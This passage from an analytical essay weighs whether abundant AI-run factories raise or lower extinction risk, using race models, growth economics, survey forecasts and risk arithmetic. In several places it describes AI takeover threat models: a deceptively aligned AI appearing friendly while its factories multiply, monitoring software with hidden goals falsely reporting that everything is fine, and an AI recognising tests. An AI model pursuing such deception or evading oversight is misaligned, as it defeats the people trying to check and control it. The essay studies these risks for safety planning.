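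Goldstein expects both people and AI systems to misjudge their chances in a war. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win, no such war has happened before, and many people may refuse to believe that AI could be an opponent. Power would also keep shifting towards AI, sometimes in sudden jumps. Compromise would be hard because the most important disputes would be about power. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people if they let it improve itself.

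A war between people and AI might also be harder to limit than a war between countries. Countries have sometimes spared each other's cities because both had cities to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or territory to threaten, and their data centres could be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein uses a simple game in which both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone faces disaster. With his numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. People and AI would have no shared history to base that belief on.

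This analysis fits an openly hostile AI better than a deceptively aligned one. An AI whose relative power is growing should avoid bargaining and appear friendly while the factories multiply. People would be the declining side without knowing it, so they would miss the period when acting could still help. Extinction through such a conflict would count towards m, the risk from AI takeover.

Goldstein's remedies include capping improvements in AI, giving AI systems property rights so that they gain from trade, and giving them a territory such as Antarctica. A cap would help whether or not the AI was honest about its goals. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but if it had its own mines, power stations and factories, it would also make it easier for AI to become self-sufficient.

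### Why rivals cut corners

Rivalry can endanger humanity without causing a war, because people who fear losing a race take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team would hate to see its rival win.

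For two teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's, the best choice works out as

s = μ/(2e)

with a maximum of 1. If μ is 1 and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, then e is 1, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If e is one half, both choose full safety. If e is 1 but ability matters half as much, so that μ is 0.5, the risk rises to 75 per cent, because cutting corners then does more to decide who wins.

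Less obviously, adding more teams or giving them more information can also increase the danger. If both teams know each other's exact capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With μ and e both equal to 1, the average risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. This conflicts with *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which tentatively recommends more openness about AI capabilities because ignorance can lead to war. Openness about safety measures would avoid much of this conflict. If each team could check that the other was being careful, neither would have to cut corners for fear that the other already had.

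Whether a larger prize makes developers hurry less depends on what the loser gets. Multiplying all payoffs by a thousand changes nothing, because only their ratios matter. But developers already have something to lose. Suppose each side now has wealth worth 1, winning adds a prize, and a disaster destroys everything. The model gives these risks of disaster when μ equals 1.

| Prize compared with each side's present wealth | Winner takes all | Loser gets 40 per cent |
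|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 33 per cent | 0 |
| 9 times | 44 per cent | 0 |
| 999 times | 50 per cent | 0 |

If the winner takes everything, a larger prize makes the race more dangerous, because what the teams already have seems small next to what they could win. If the loser can count on at least a third of the prize, both teams choose full safety however large the prize is. The resulting zero risk is unrealistic, since even careful developers make mistakes, but it is plausible that sharing the prize makes the race safer. This gives Drexler's argument a second use, because abundance can make people more careful if they expect to share it. However, the loser has to trust the winner to share, and the winner might by then be too strong for anyone to enforce an agreement against it.

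Later work looks for other ways to calm the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Rivals who believe they share a serious danger have a common interest in avoiding it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In the race model, a country confident that it could cope with coming second would have a lower e.

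Short safety reviews would put a country only slightly behind its rivals, as they would a company, but long ones could put it far behind. Suppose two equal countries double their machines every year, and one pauses while the other carries on. A one-week pause to inspect new factories would reduce its share of their combined capacity from 50 to about 49.7 per cent. A six-month pause would reduce it to 41 per cent, and a two-year pause to 20 per cent. Research on hidden goals could easily take years, so fear of a rival could be a strong reason not to wait for it unless the rival waits too.

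If AI takeover is already a much larger risk than war, hurry could easily lead to more deaths than preventive war. A government can add to the takeover risk without deciding to go to war, just by putting AI in charge of its factories a year earlier than it would have without a rival.

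## What wealth and machines can do for safety

Fear of a rival can make a government give up safety for speed. Wealth may instead make people favour safety, because those who already have plenty gain little from more and still lose everything if they die. Abundant machines could also protect people directly by making air filters, stocking food and building defences. These protections are likely to help a lot against pandemics and famine, but much less against an AI system whose goals nobody can check.

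### What people would risk to get richer

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. It starts from a typical estimate that a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, as in Drexler's logarithmic measure. If γ is 2, Jones's figures give

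u = 7 − 1/c

where u is wellbeing per year, c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and death counts as zero. Life today is then worth 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

Jones considers AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. In his model, people should use it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when the expected loss from another year's risk equals the gain from another year's growth. The stopping point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold, at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should never start with either value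 of γ.

In a second version, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | For 10 per cent growth | For infinite consumption | For 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

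If γ is 2 or more, the hope of longer lives justifies far more risk than any amount of wealth does. Cheap goods alone would therefore be a poor reason to risk extinction, but a promise to cure ageing might persuade many people to accept that risk.

The same formula implies that people should become much more careful as they get richer. If γ is 2, growth of 10 per cent justifies a yearly risk of up to about 1.7 per cent today, but only about 0.14 per cent once consumption is ten times as high. That is a strong reason to expect abundance to make people cautious. However, this caution would come only after the machines had made them rich, and much of the danger might come earlier.

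Jones's calculation treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though many would consider extinction worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds this option, along with economic growth that doesn't come from AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

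### How faster growth could make survival more likely

Growth could improve humanity's chances of survival even if every new technology is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show how in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They add up the hazard rate of catastrophe over all future years to get a total, X, and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Catastrophe includes a permanent and complete loss of human welfare, so surviving requires more than avoiding extinction.

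If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on which technologies people have, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping at a dangerous level would then be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe if it never falls.

The other part concerns wealth. In the model, a society could consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but it chooses to consume only a fraction x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

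δ = kA^α x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how much technology raises the risk, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. A poor society sets x at 1 because it needs the consumption, so the hazard rate rises as technology improves. Once people are rich enough, they value safety more than extra goods, x falls, and the hazard rate can fall with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after an older theory that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

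In the paper's main example, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 per cent today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

Risk eventually falls, but the fall is slow and expensive. With these numbers, potential consumption has to grow 32-fold in the long run for the hazard rate to halve, while actual consumption grows only fourfold. That 32-fold growth takes about 173 years at 2 per cent a year, but only five years if the economy doubles every year. An industrial explosion could greatly shorten the dangerous period, provided that governments diverted most of the new output to safety almost as fast as it appeared.

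### Risk that money can't remove

Even in this model, wealth makes survival possible only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, people always value safety too little, relative to consumption, for the hazard rate to fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

Safety spending also has to be effective enough to keep up with technology, which requires β to be larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A while consumption stays the same halves the hazard rate. If α is 2 and β is 1.5, doubling A raises it by 41 per cent even if all the extra output goes to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The philosopher Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, arguing that technology, rather than consumption, probably causes the most worrying risks. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, he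 thought this left little reason to expect wealth to reduce them. The 2024 model lets technology raise the risk directly, but it still assumes that safety spending can outpace technology. That assumption is reasonable for pandemics but much more doubtful for deceptive AI.

Some risks also come from the speed of change. Suppose doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. The change then takes half as long, so total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). It falls by 29 per cent if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises by 41 per cent if ζ is 1.5. For self-building factories, ζ is probably above 1, because faster building spreads a hidden fault to many more machines in the time people need to find it.

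Safety spending can offset some of this. In the main example, once that spending has begun, a brief speed-up lowers total risk if ζ is below 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result relies on measures that cover many dangers at once. One system that monitors sewage for viruses can cover any number of laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Checking AI involves both kinds of measure, since one good test for hidden goals could work for every system, but somebody would still have to inspect each factory.

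Faster growth can also do harm if it doesn't speed up improvements in safety. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve with the square of time, however fast other technology advances. Survival is possible if technology grows like the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows like time to the power of 1.5. Research on AI deception might be like this, because it depends on slow human judgement. Doubling the number of factories wouldn't double the speed of that research, so the machines could get further ahead of the methods for checking them.

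The model also assumes that a sensible planner chooses how much to spend. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of the total effort, because it leaves out regulation and work that reduces the risk while pursuing other aims. But Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. If governments neglect cheap precautions now, greater wealth alone may not change their behaviour.

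Fear of being conquered can also outweigh the caution that comes with wealth. One critic raised this objection in an online discussion of a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, arguing that countries may spend on dangerous technology to protect themselves, however much they consume. AI, rather than people, could also end up deciding how much caution to take. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers AI whose values become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption raises the risk. Such an AI might never take the necessary precautions.

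In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it only weakly supports letting factories double every year, because that would speed up one kind of technology far more than the others.

### How much safety to buy

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates a sensible budget for reducing AI risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person.

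In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction over ten years, and money can remove at most half of this risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, even if people care only about those already alive. The remaining risk, in per cent, is

0.5 + 0.5e^(−6.9s)

where s is the share of today's output that goes to safety. At 15.8 per cent, about 0.67 per cent remains.

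These numbers are very uncertain, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

An economy ten times as large that spent the same share on safety would reduce the risk from 0.67 to 0.50 per cent, if safety work cost the same. Further growth wouldn't help, because money can remove at most half of the original 1 per cent risk. If the extra machines had raised that original risk to 1.5 per cent, at least 0.75 per cent would remain, which is more than the 0.67 per cent the poorer society faced. Abundance therefore improves safety only if the protection it pays for reduces risk by more than the machines add.

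### Masks, food and shelters

Protection against pandemics is already cheap compared with the world's yearly output of about $115 trillion. The prices in this table are rough assumptions and leave out distribution, storage and upkeep.

| Protection | Assumed price | Total cost | Share of yearly world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reusable respirator for everyone | $30 each | $250 billion | 0.2 per cent |
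| An air purifier for every two people | $200 each | $820 billion | 0.7 per cent |
| A year's supply of grain for everyone | $250 a tonne | $450 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| Shelter for 100,000 people | $1 million a place | $100 billion | 0.1 per cent |

Together these cost about 1.4 per cent of one year's output, far less than Jones's main estimate of what people should spend on AI risk alone, so a lack of money is evidently not the main obstacle. Cheap manufacturing would still help in an emergency, because robot factories could switch to making masks within days if they already had the designs and materials.

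Clean air could end some epidemics without a vaccine. If purifiers cleaned a room's air twelve times an hour instead of twice, the air would hold about a sixth as much virus. Suppose each sick person would otherwise infect three others. If nine in ten infections happened in rooms with purifiers, that number would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. If only six in ten did, it would fall to 1.5 and the disease would keep spreading. People would then also need respirators, at least when caring for the sick or delivering food.

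Famine is harder to prepare for. Feeding everyone for a year would take about 1.8 billion tonnes of grain, roughly 60 per cent of a year's cereal harvest, so people would have to build up the store over many years or grow much more. After a large nuclear war, soot could block sunlight and ruin harvests for several years, longer than a year's supply would last.

Abundant machines could help more here by producing food without sunlight. Some bacteria can live on hydrogen, which factories can make from water and electricity. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food, feeding one person would take 500 watts, and feeding everyone would take about 4 trillion watts. That is somewhat more than all the electricity the world produces today, but about 15 per cent of the supply after three doublings. In Binder's model, those doublings take about five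 to eight years once machines can do all the work. Growing crops under lamps would take perhaps twenty times as much power as growing bacteria. Either way, the power stations would have to survive the war and keep running in the dark, so an economy that depended on solar panels would be badly prepared.

Humanity survives as long as some people live, so a few communities in well-supplied shelters could matter more than a modest improvement in everyone's protection. The shelters would need their own air, water, food and repair equipment for years. They would be most valuable against an engineered disease that spread everywhere before anyone noticed it. They would add little where people were likely to survive anyway, for example on remote islands after a nuclear war.

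Most of these measures would do little to stop a hostile AI that already controlled many machines. Its robots could break into shelters, burn grain stores and cut off electricity. Respirators would help against an AI whose only weapon was a pathogen, because a simple mask works no matter who made the disease and can't be switched off remotely. Internet-connected air purifiers would be less reliable, since the AI might disable them.

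Food stores might help more before an AI takeover than during one. People would find it easier to shut down AI systems if they had a year's food and knew how to distribute it without AI. That would make them more likely to regain control while AI still needed human workers. Unlike research on hidden goals, storing food doesn't require a way to tell which systems are honest.

### Defence against a richer neighbour

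Drexler thinks machines could also protect states from one another. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that a country's vast resources don't threaten its neighbours unless it uses them to attack. If AI-run industry could quickly build enough defensive systems to make attacks pointless, a state could be safe beside a much richer one. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* adds that governments could keep competing for now while planning a coordinated shift to defence later.

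But the same factories can also make offensive weapons. If a state has a quarter of its rival's output and both spend the same share on the military, each dollar of its defence has to defeat four dollars of attack. Growth doesn't change this ratio if both economies grow at the same rate. The smaller state would be safe only if defence was much cheaper than attack, which depends on the weapons.

Recent wars provide some discouraging evidence. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russia's Lancet attack drones cost $30,000 to $35,000 each and have destroyed equipment often worth millions. Noema's *The Warfare of the Future Is Already Here* reports that cheap Iranian drones did the most damage to vital infrastructure in the rich Gulf states during the recent war, so wealth alone did not protect them. The price of a target shows why a drone is worth launching, but the cost of defense depends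 on the price and accuracy of interceptors. A $5,000 interceptor that always hit would stop a $30,000 drone for a sixth of its price, which would be a large enough advantage for the smaller state. If it hit only half the time, the defender would need two interceptors per drone on average, and the advantage would fall to three to one, which would be too small.

Nuclear weapons require a much better defence. A shield that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would let through ten out of 1,000, and 100 if the attacker built ten times as many. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare. Cheap manufacturing could make them more common unless governments kept tight control of uranium and plutonium.

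Some equipment that looks defensive could make war more likely. An OpenAI paper on international security considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. Missile submarines deter attacks because they are hard to find, and America's newest ones might become easy to find decades before they are due to retire. A navy could honestly describe a vast network of sensors as protection, while a rival saw it as preparation to destroy the rival's own missile submarines. Air filters and food stores don't have this problem, so they would be safer to build first.

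States would also need to know what their rivals were building. Drexler proposes structured transparency, which means revealing specific facts while keeping other information secret. For example, inspectors could learn whether a factory had made any drone engines without seeing its other designs. His tools include automatic redaction, limits on which questions inspectors may ask and how often, and permissions that require several parties to agree. In *Security Without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) suggests that such systems could look for bioterrorism or rogue AI without mass surveillance.

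AI could help by examining secret records and reporting only what the parties have agreed to share, an idea also found in *Defense Favoured Coordination*. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) recommend designing different kinds of oversight together, because separate solutions can leave significant gaps. An accurate record of one factory would give little assurance if another was hidden underground.

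Inspection would also have to keep up with production. If a country could secretly make a million drones between monthly visits, it could make eight million after three doublings. Inspectors would then need to visit about every four days to keep the number at a million. Continuous sensors could replace these visits, but both countries would have to trust the sensors and the software that read them. If that software were an AI with hidden goals, it could report that everything was fine while the factories armed it. Countries would therefore do better to use simple devices that both sides can take apart, at least for the most important checks.

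These measures could make war between states less likely but still leave people exposed to takeover by the AI that runs the defences. Inspections would help prevent a takeover mainly by exposing secret factories and chip supplies, which an AI would need whatever its goals were.

### Whether comfort would buy time

Researchers may need years to learn how to detect an AI's hidden goals, so wealth might help most by making people willing to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was more than about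 97 per cent.

This calculation concerns the interests of people now alive, who could gain from a gamble that is bad for humanity's survival. An 80 per cent chance of 1,400 more years is much better for most individuals than a guaranteed 40, but it comes with a 20 per cent chance of extinction. In an introductory note, Bostrom stresses that he has not worked out which timing would minimise existential risk, and he has told critics that he would not endorse this point of view overall. Haggstrom still finds the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent, as he writes in *Full Speed Ahead*. The calculation is nevertheless useful for predicting what people will want, even if it is a poor guide to what they should do.

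When Bostrom allows for safety research, he finds that the best delay is often between a few months and a few years. In many cases he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full use, because researchers could learn a lot by studying the system itself. That plan works only if the system is safe to study and the tests are informative, which is doubtful if the system can recognise a test.

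Abundance could make people willing to wait longer for safer AI, especially if it brought better medicine. If ordinary AI had already raised remaining life expectancy to 400 years, the acceptable risk from superintelligence would fall from 97 to about 71 per cent. If people could already expect 1,400 good years, superintelligence that offered nothing better would not be worth any risk. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment sure to cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent within five years. People might then wait 50 years for safer AI, because no more of them would die in that time than in ten years now.

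The effect of more goods is less certain. Suppose the economy is about to grow a thousandfold and a one-year pause would delay all of that growth. By Jones's measures, the pause would be as bad for a person as losing about 14 months of life if γ is 1, but only two months if γ is 2. After the first four doublings, the loss would fall to nearly six months in the first case and three days in the second. Greater wealth therefore reduces the loss from waiting in both cases, and almost eliminates it if γ is 2 or more.

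People might not feel this in time, because the machines would probably come some years before the cheap goods. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are healthy and comfortable. Sharing goods and medicine early could therefore make a pause more popular. If a few owners took most of the gains, they might be content to wait while almost everyone else was impatient. The owners might also oppose a pause because they wanted more power than their rivals, and being comfortable would not change that.

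Pausing the development of more capable AI would not require shutting down the machines people already have. Drexler points out that a trained AI model can keep working without learning anything new, so existing systems could run farms and hospitals during the pause. People would keep many of the benefits, which would make the pause much easier to bear. The pause would be less safe if existing systems already had hidden goals, because the factories under their control could keep multiplying.

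Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to the military or to less careful countries, and a pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept one later. AI could also advance very suddenly after the pause if computing power had built up in the meantime. Abundant machines would make this danger much worse. If the number of chips doubled every year during a three-year pause, developers would have eight times as much computing power when it ended. Governments could prevent this by limiting chip production too, but they would have to give up some of the growth that made the pause bearable.

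## Adding the effects together

Abundant machines could lower the risks from war and pandemics while raising the risk of AI takeover. The net effect on humanity's chance of survival depends on how large each risk is to begin with and how much the machines change it. Forecasters' published estimates of the risks differ enormously. Estimates of how much the machines would change them are mostly guesses, but simple arithmetic can show which guesses affect the answer.

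### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to answering the question. In May and June the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

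This fivefold difference is between strong AI and weak AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of abundant machines. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is also far short of extinction.

In the survey's rapid case, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. In the slow case, AI's share was about 30 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 7 per cent. The risk from everything except AI is therefore about 5 per cent in both cases. This calculation is rough, since medians don't necessarily add up, but the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes.

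Most surveys that ask about extinction combine it with disempowerment, so their results are too high to use directly as m. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, who were predictably more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

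| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5 per cent, mean 16.2 per cent |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25 per cent, range 5 to 95 per cent |
| Worried experts among the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20 per cent |
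| Sceptics among the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12 per cent |

Individual estimates vary even more. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites one AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent and another who reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10 to 20 per cent, but says anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

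Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, were less worried about AI than AI experts were. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the experts gave it 12 per cent. In the 2026 survey, however, superforecasters were the more worried group on at least one question. They saw a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. Such an event could be far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the two groups may still disagree about extinction.

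There are fewer recent forecasts for war and pandemics. The superforecasters of 2022 gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and engineered pathogens 0.8 per cent. Extinction is less likely. In 2020, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 0.1 per cent from nuclear war, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 10 per cent from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an early 2025 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, which put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 per cent, with about 8 points from AI and 1 from everything else. The Metaculus forecasters may be too optimistic, since nobody could penalise them for underestimating the risk if humanity died out.

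The values used so far, 1 per cent for w, 10 per cent for m and 2 per cent for b, are therefore reasonable as illustrations. The value for w favours the hopeful side, because it is ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

### How often takeover would mean extinction

The value of m depends on how often an AI takeover would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about 25 per cent of takeovers would do so, and that on average about half of humanity would die. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. Even a slight concern for people might therefore save them, unless the AI was very impatient or several AI systems were racing to expand. One reader replied that the chance of AI caring even a little was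 no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction much more likely.

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent in a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. A quarter of that is about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent used here.

Abundant machines matter directly to Greenblatt's estimate because about 15 of its 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, in which factories and power plants kill people by ruining the environment they live in. Without industrial expansion, his other causes of extinction would leave a risk of about 9 per cent. If takeover had a 40 per cent chance, m would then be about 3.5 per cent instead of 10. This calculation overstates how much a shortage of machines would protect people, because an AI that had taken over could build them later. The shortage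 would help only if people used the delay to regain control.

### The most that peace can add

Suppose that abundance removed all risk of extinction through war. The takeover risk that would cancel this gain is

m′ = m + w(1 − m)

If w is 1 per cent and m is 10 per cent, m′ is 10.9 per cent. A rise in takeover risk from 10 to about 11 per cent would therefore cancel out even the best possible result for peace. The next table repeats the calculation with other values, including the sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent as a very low m.

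| Risk from war | Risk from takeover | Takeover risk that cancels complete peace | Increase in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 10.1 per cent | 1.01 times |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 10.9 per cent | 1.09 times |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 1.45 times |
| 1 per cent | 25 per cent | 25.8 per cent | 1.03 times |
| 1 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 1.12 per cent | 9.3 times |
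| 0.1 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 0.22 per cent | 1.8 times |

For someone who thinks AI takeover is almost impossible, peace is clearly the larger effect. To cancel the benefit of peace, the machines would have to make takeover about nine times as likely. But someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone might also doubt that nuclear war could, and then the machines would only have to make takeover about twice as likely.

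Abundance would not end all wars, especially not those over power or policy. If it reduced w by a fifth, a rise in m from 10 to 10.2 per cent would cancel the gain.

Protection against pandemics could be as valuable as peace. Halving b from 2 to 1 per cent would improve survival about as much as removing w entirely. If abundance did both, m would have to rise to 11.8 per cent to cancel the gain. But much of this gain doesn't depend on abundant machines, because governments can already afford respirators, air purifiers and food stores.

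### If calmer rivals hurry less

Peace could help much more if it also made AI safer. Countries that feared each other less might take longer to test AI systems before putting them in charge of factories and weapons. Let a be the proportional increase in takeover risk from giving machines more autonomy, and h the proportional decrease from less hurry. The new takeover risk is

m′ = m(1 + a)(1 − h)

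If war risk stays the same, h must be at least a/(1 + a) to keep the chance of survival from falling. The table shows how large the decrease must be when m starts at 10 per cent.

| Takeover risk after greater autonomy | Decrease needed if war risk stays at 1 per cent | Decrease needed if war risk halves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 9 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 12.5 per cent | 20 per cent | 16 per cent |
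| 15 per cent | 33 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 48 per cent |

Halving the war risk makes little difference once autonomy has raised m by a few points. How carefully people develop AI could matter far more. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 7 per cent risk of takeover if strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years for safety work, and 75 per cent if almost nobody makes an effort. Combined with his guess about how often takeover means extinction, these estimates would put m at about 2 per cent in the best case and 19 per cent in the worst.

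Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also thinks a slowdown would help a great deal. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent if the United States and China agree to a verifiable slowdown. His team gives such a deal only a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

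The economy in Kokotajlo's plan still roughly doubles every year, so slowing AI down need not prevent abundance. But the plan relies on a treaty and inspections for stability, and the wealth comes afterwards. The plan doesn't show that the prospect of wealth would persuade rivals to sign. The treaty also limits each country's growth, because small differences in growth rates would otherwise soon become dangerous. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years.

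Abundance could therefore make rivals either calmer or more frightened. Suppose greater autonomy raises m from 10 to 12.5 per cent. If calmer rivals then reduce m by a fifth, it returns to 10 per cent, and any reduction in the risk of war is a net gain. If fear of falling behind instead raises m by a fifth, it reaches 15 per cent, and the overall chance of survival falls from 87.3 to 82.5 per cent even if war becomes no more likely.

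Delay also carries risk, because other dangers accumulate while people wait for safer AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that it is therefore reasonable to wait decades but not centuries. If war and pandemics together bring a 0.03 per cent risk of extinction each year, a ten-year delay improves the chance of survival as long as it reduces m from 10 to below about 9.7 per cent. If abundant weapons and laboratories raised the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the delay would have to reduce m to below about 7.3 per cent. Limiting the most dangerous machines as well would therefore make the delay safer.

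Some disasters might combine all these risks. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak guesses that if AI goes very badly, no single cause will explain it. He imagines job losses, a terrorist attack and government secrecy leading to an arms race, until one country thinks its robots and AI have given it a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Calming the rivalry early would help at several points in this story, so counting its effect only under w would miss most of the benefit.

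### Few machines or many, honest AI or deceptive

The effect of abundance also depends on whether the AI in charge is honest or deceptive. The table gives an illustrative chance of survival in each of four cases. It assumes that abundance halves w from 1 to 0.5 per cent and b from 2 to 1 per cent, which is generous. It also assumes that an honest AI never causes extinction through takeover, and that a deceptive one does so 20 per cent of the time with few machines and 30 per cent of the time with many.

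| | Few machines | Many machines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 97.0 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
| Deceptive AI | 77.6 per cent | 69.0 per cent |

Abundance has the largest effect when the AI is deceptive and machines are numerous, lowering the chance of survival by almost 9 percentage points. When the AI is honest, abundance barely changes the chance of survival, because war and pandemics were unlikely to kill everyone anyway. It could still greatly affect how people live and who holds power.

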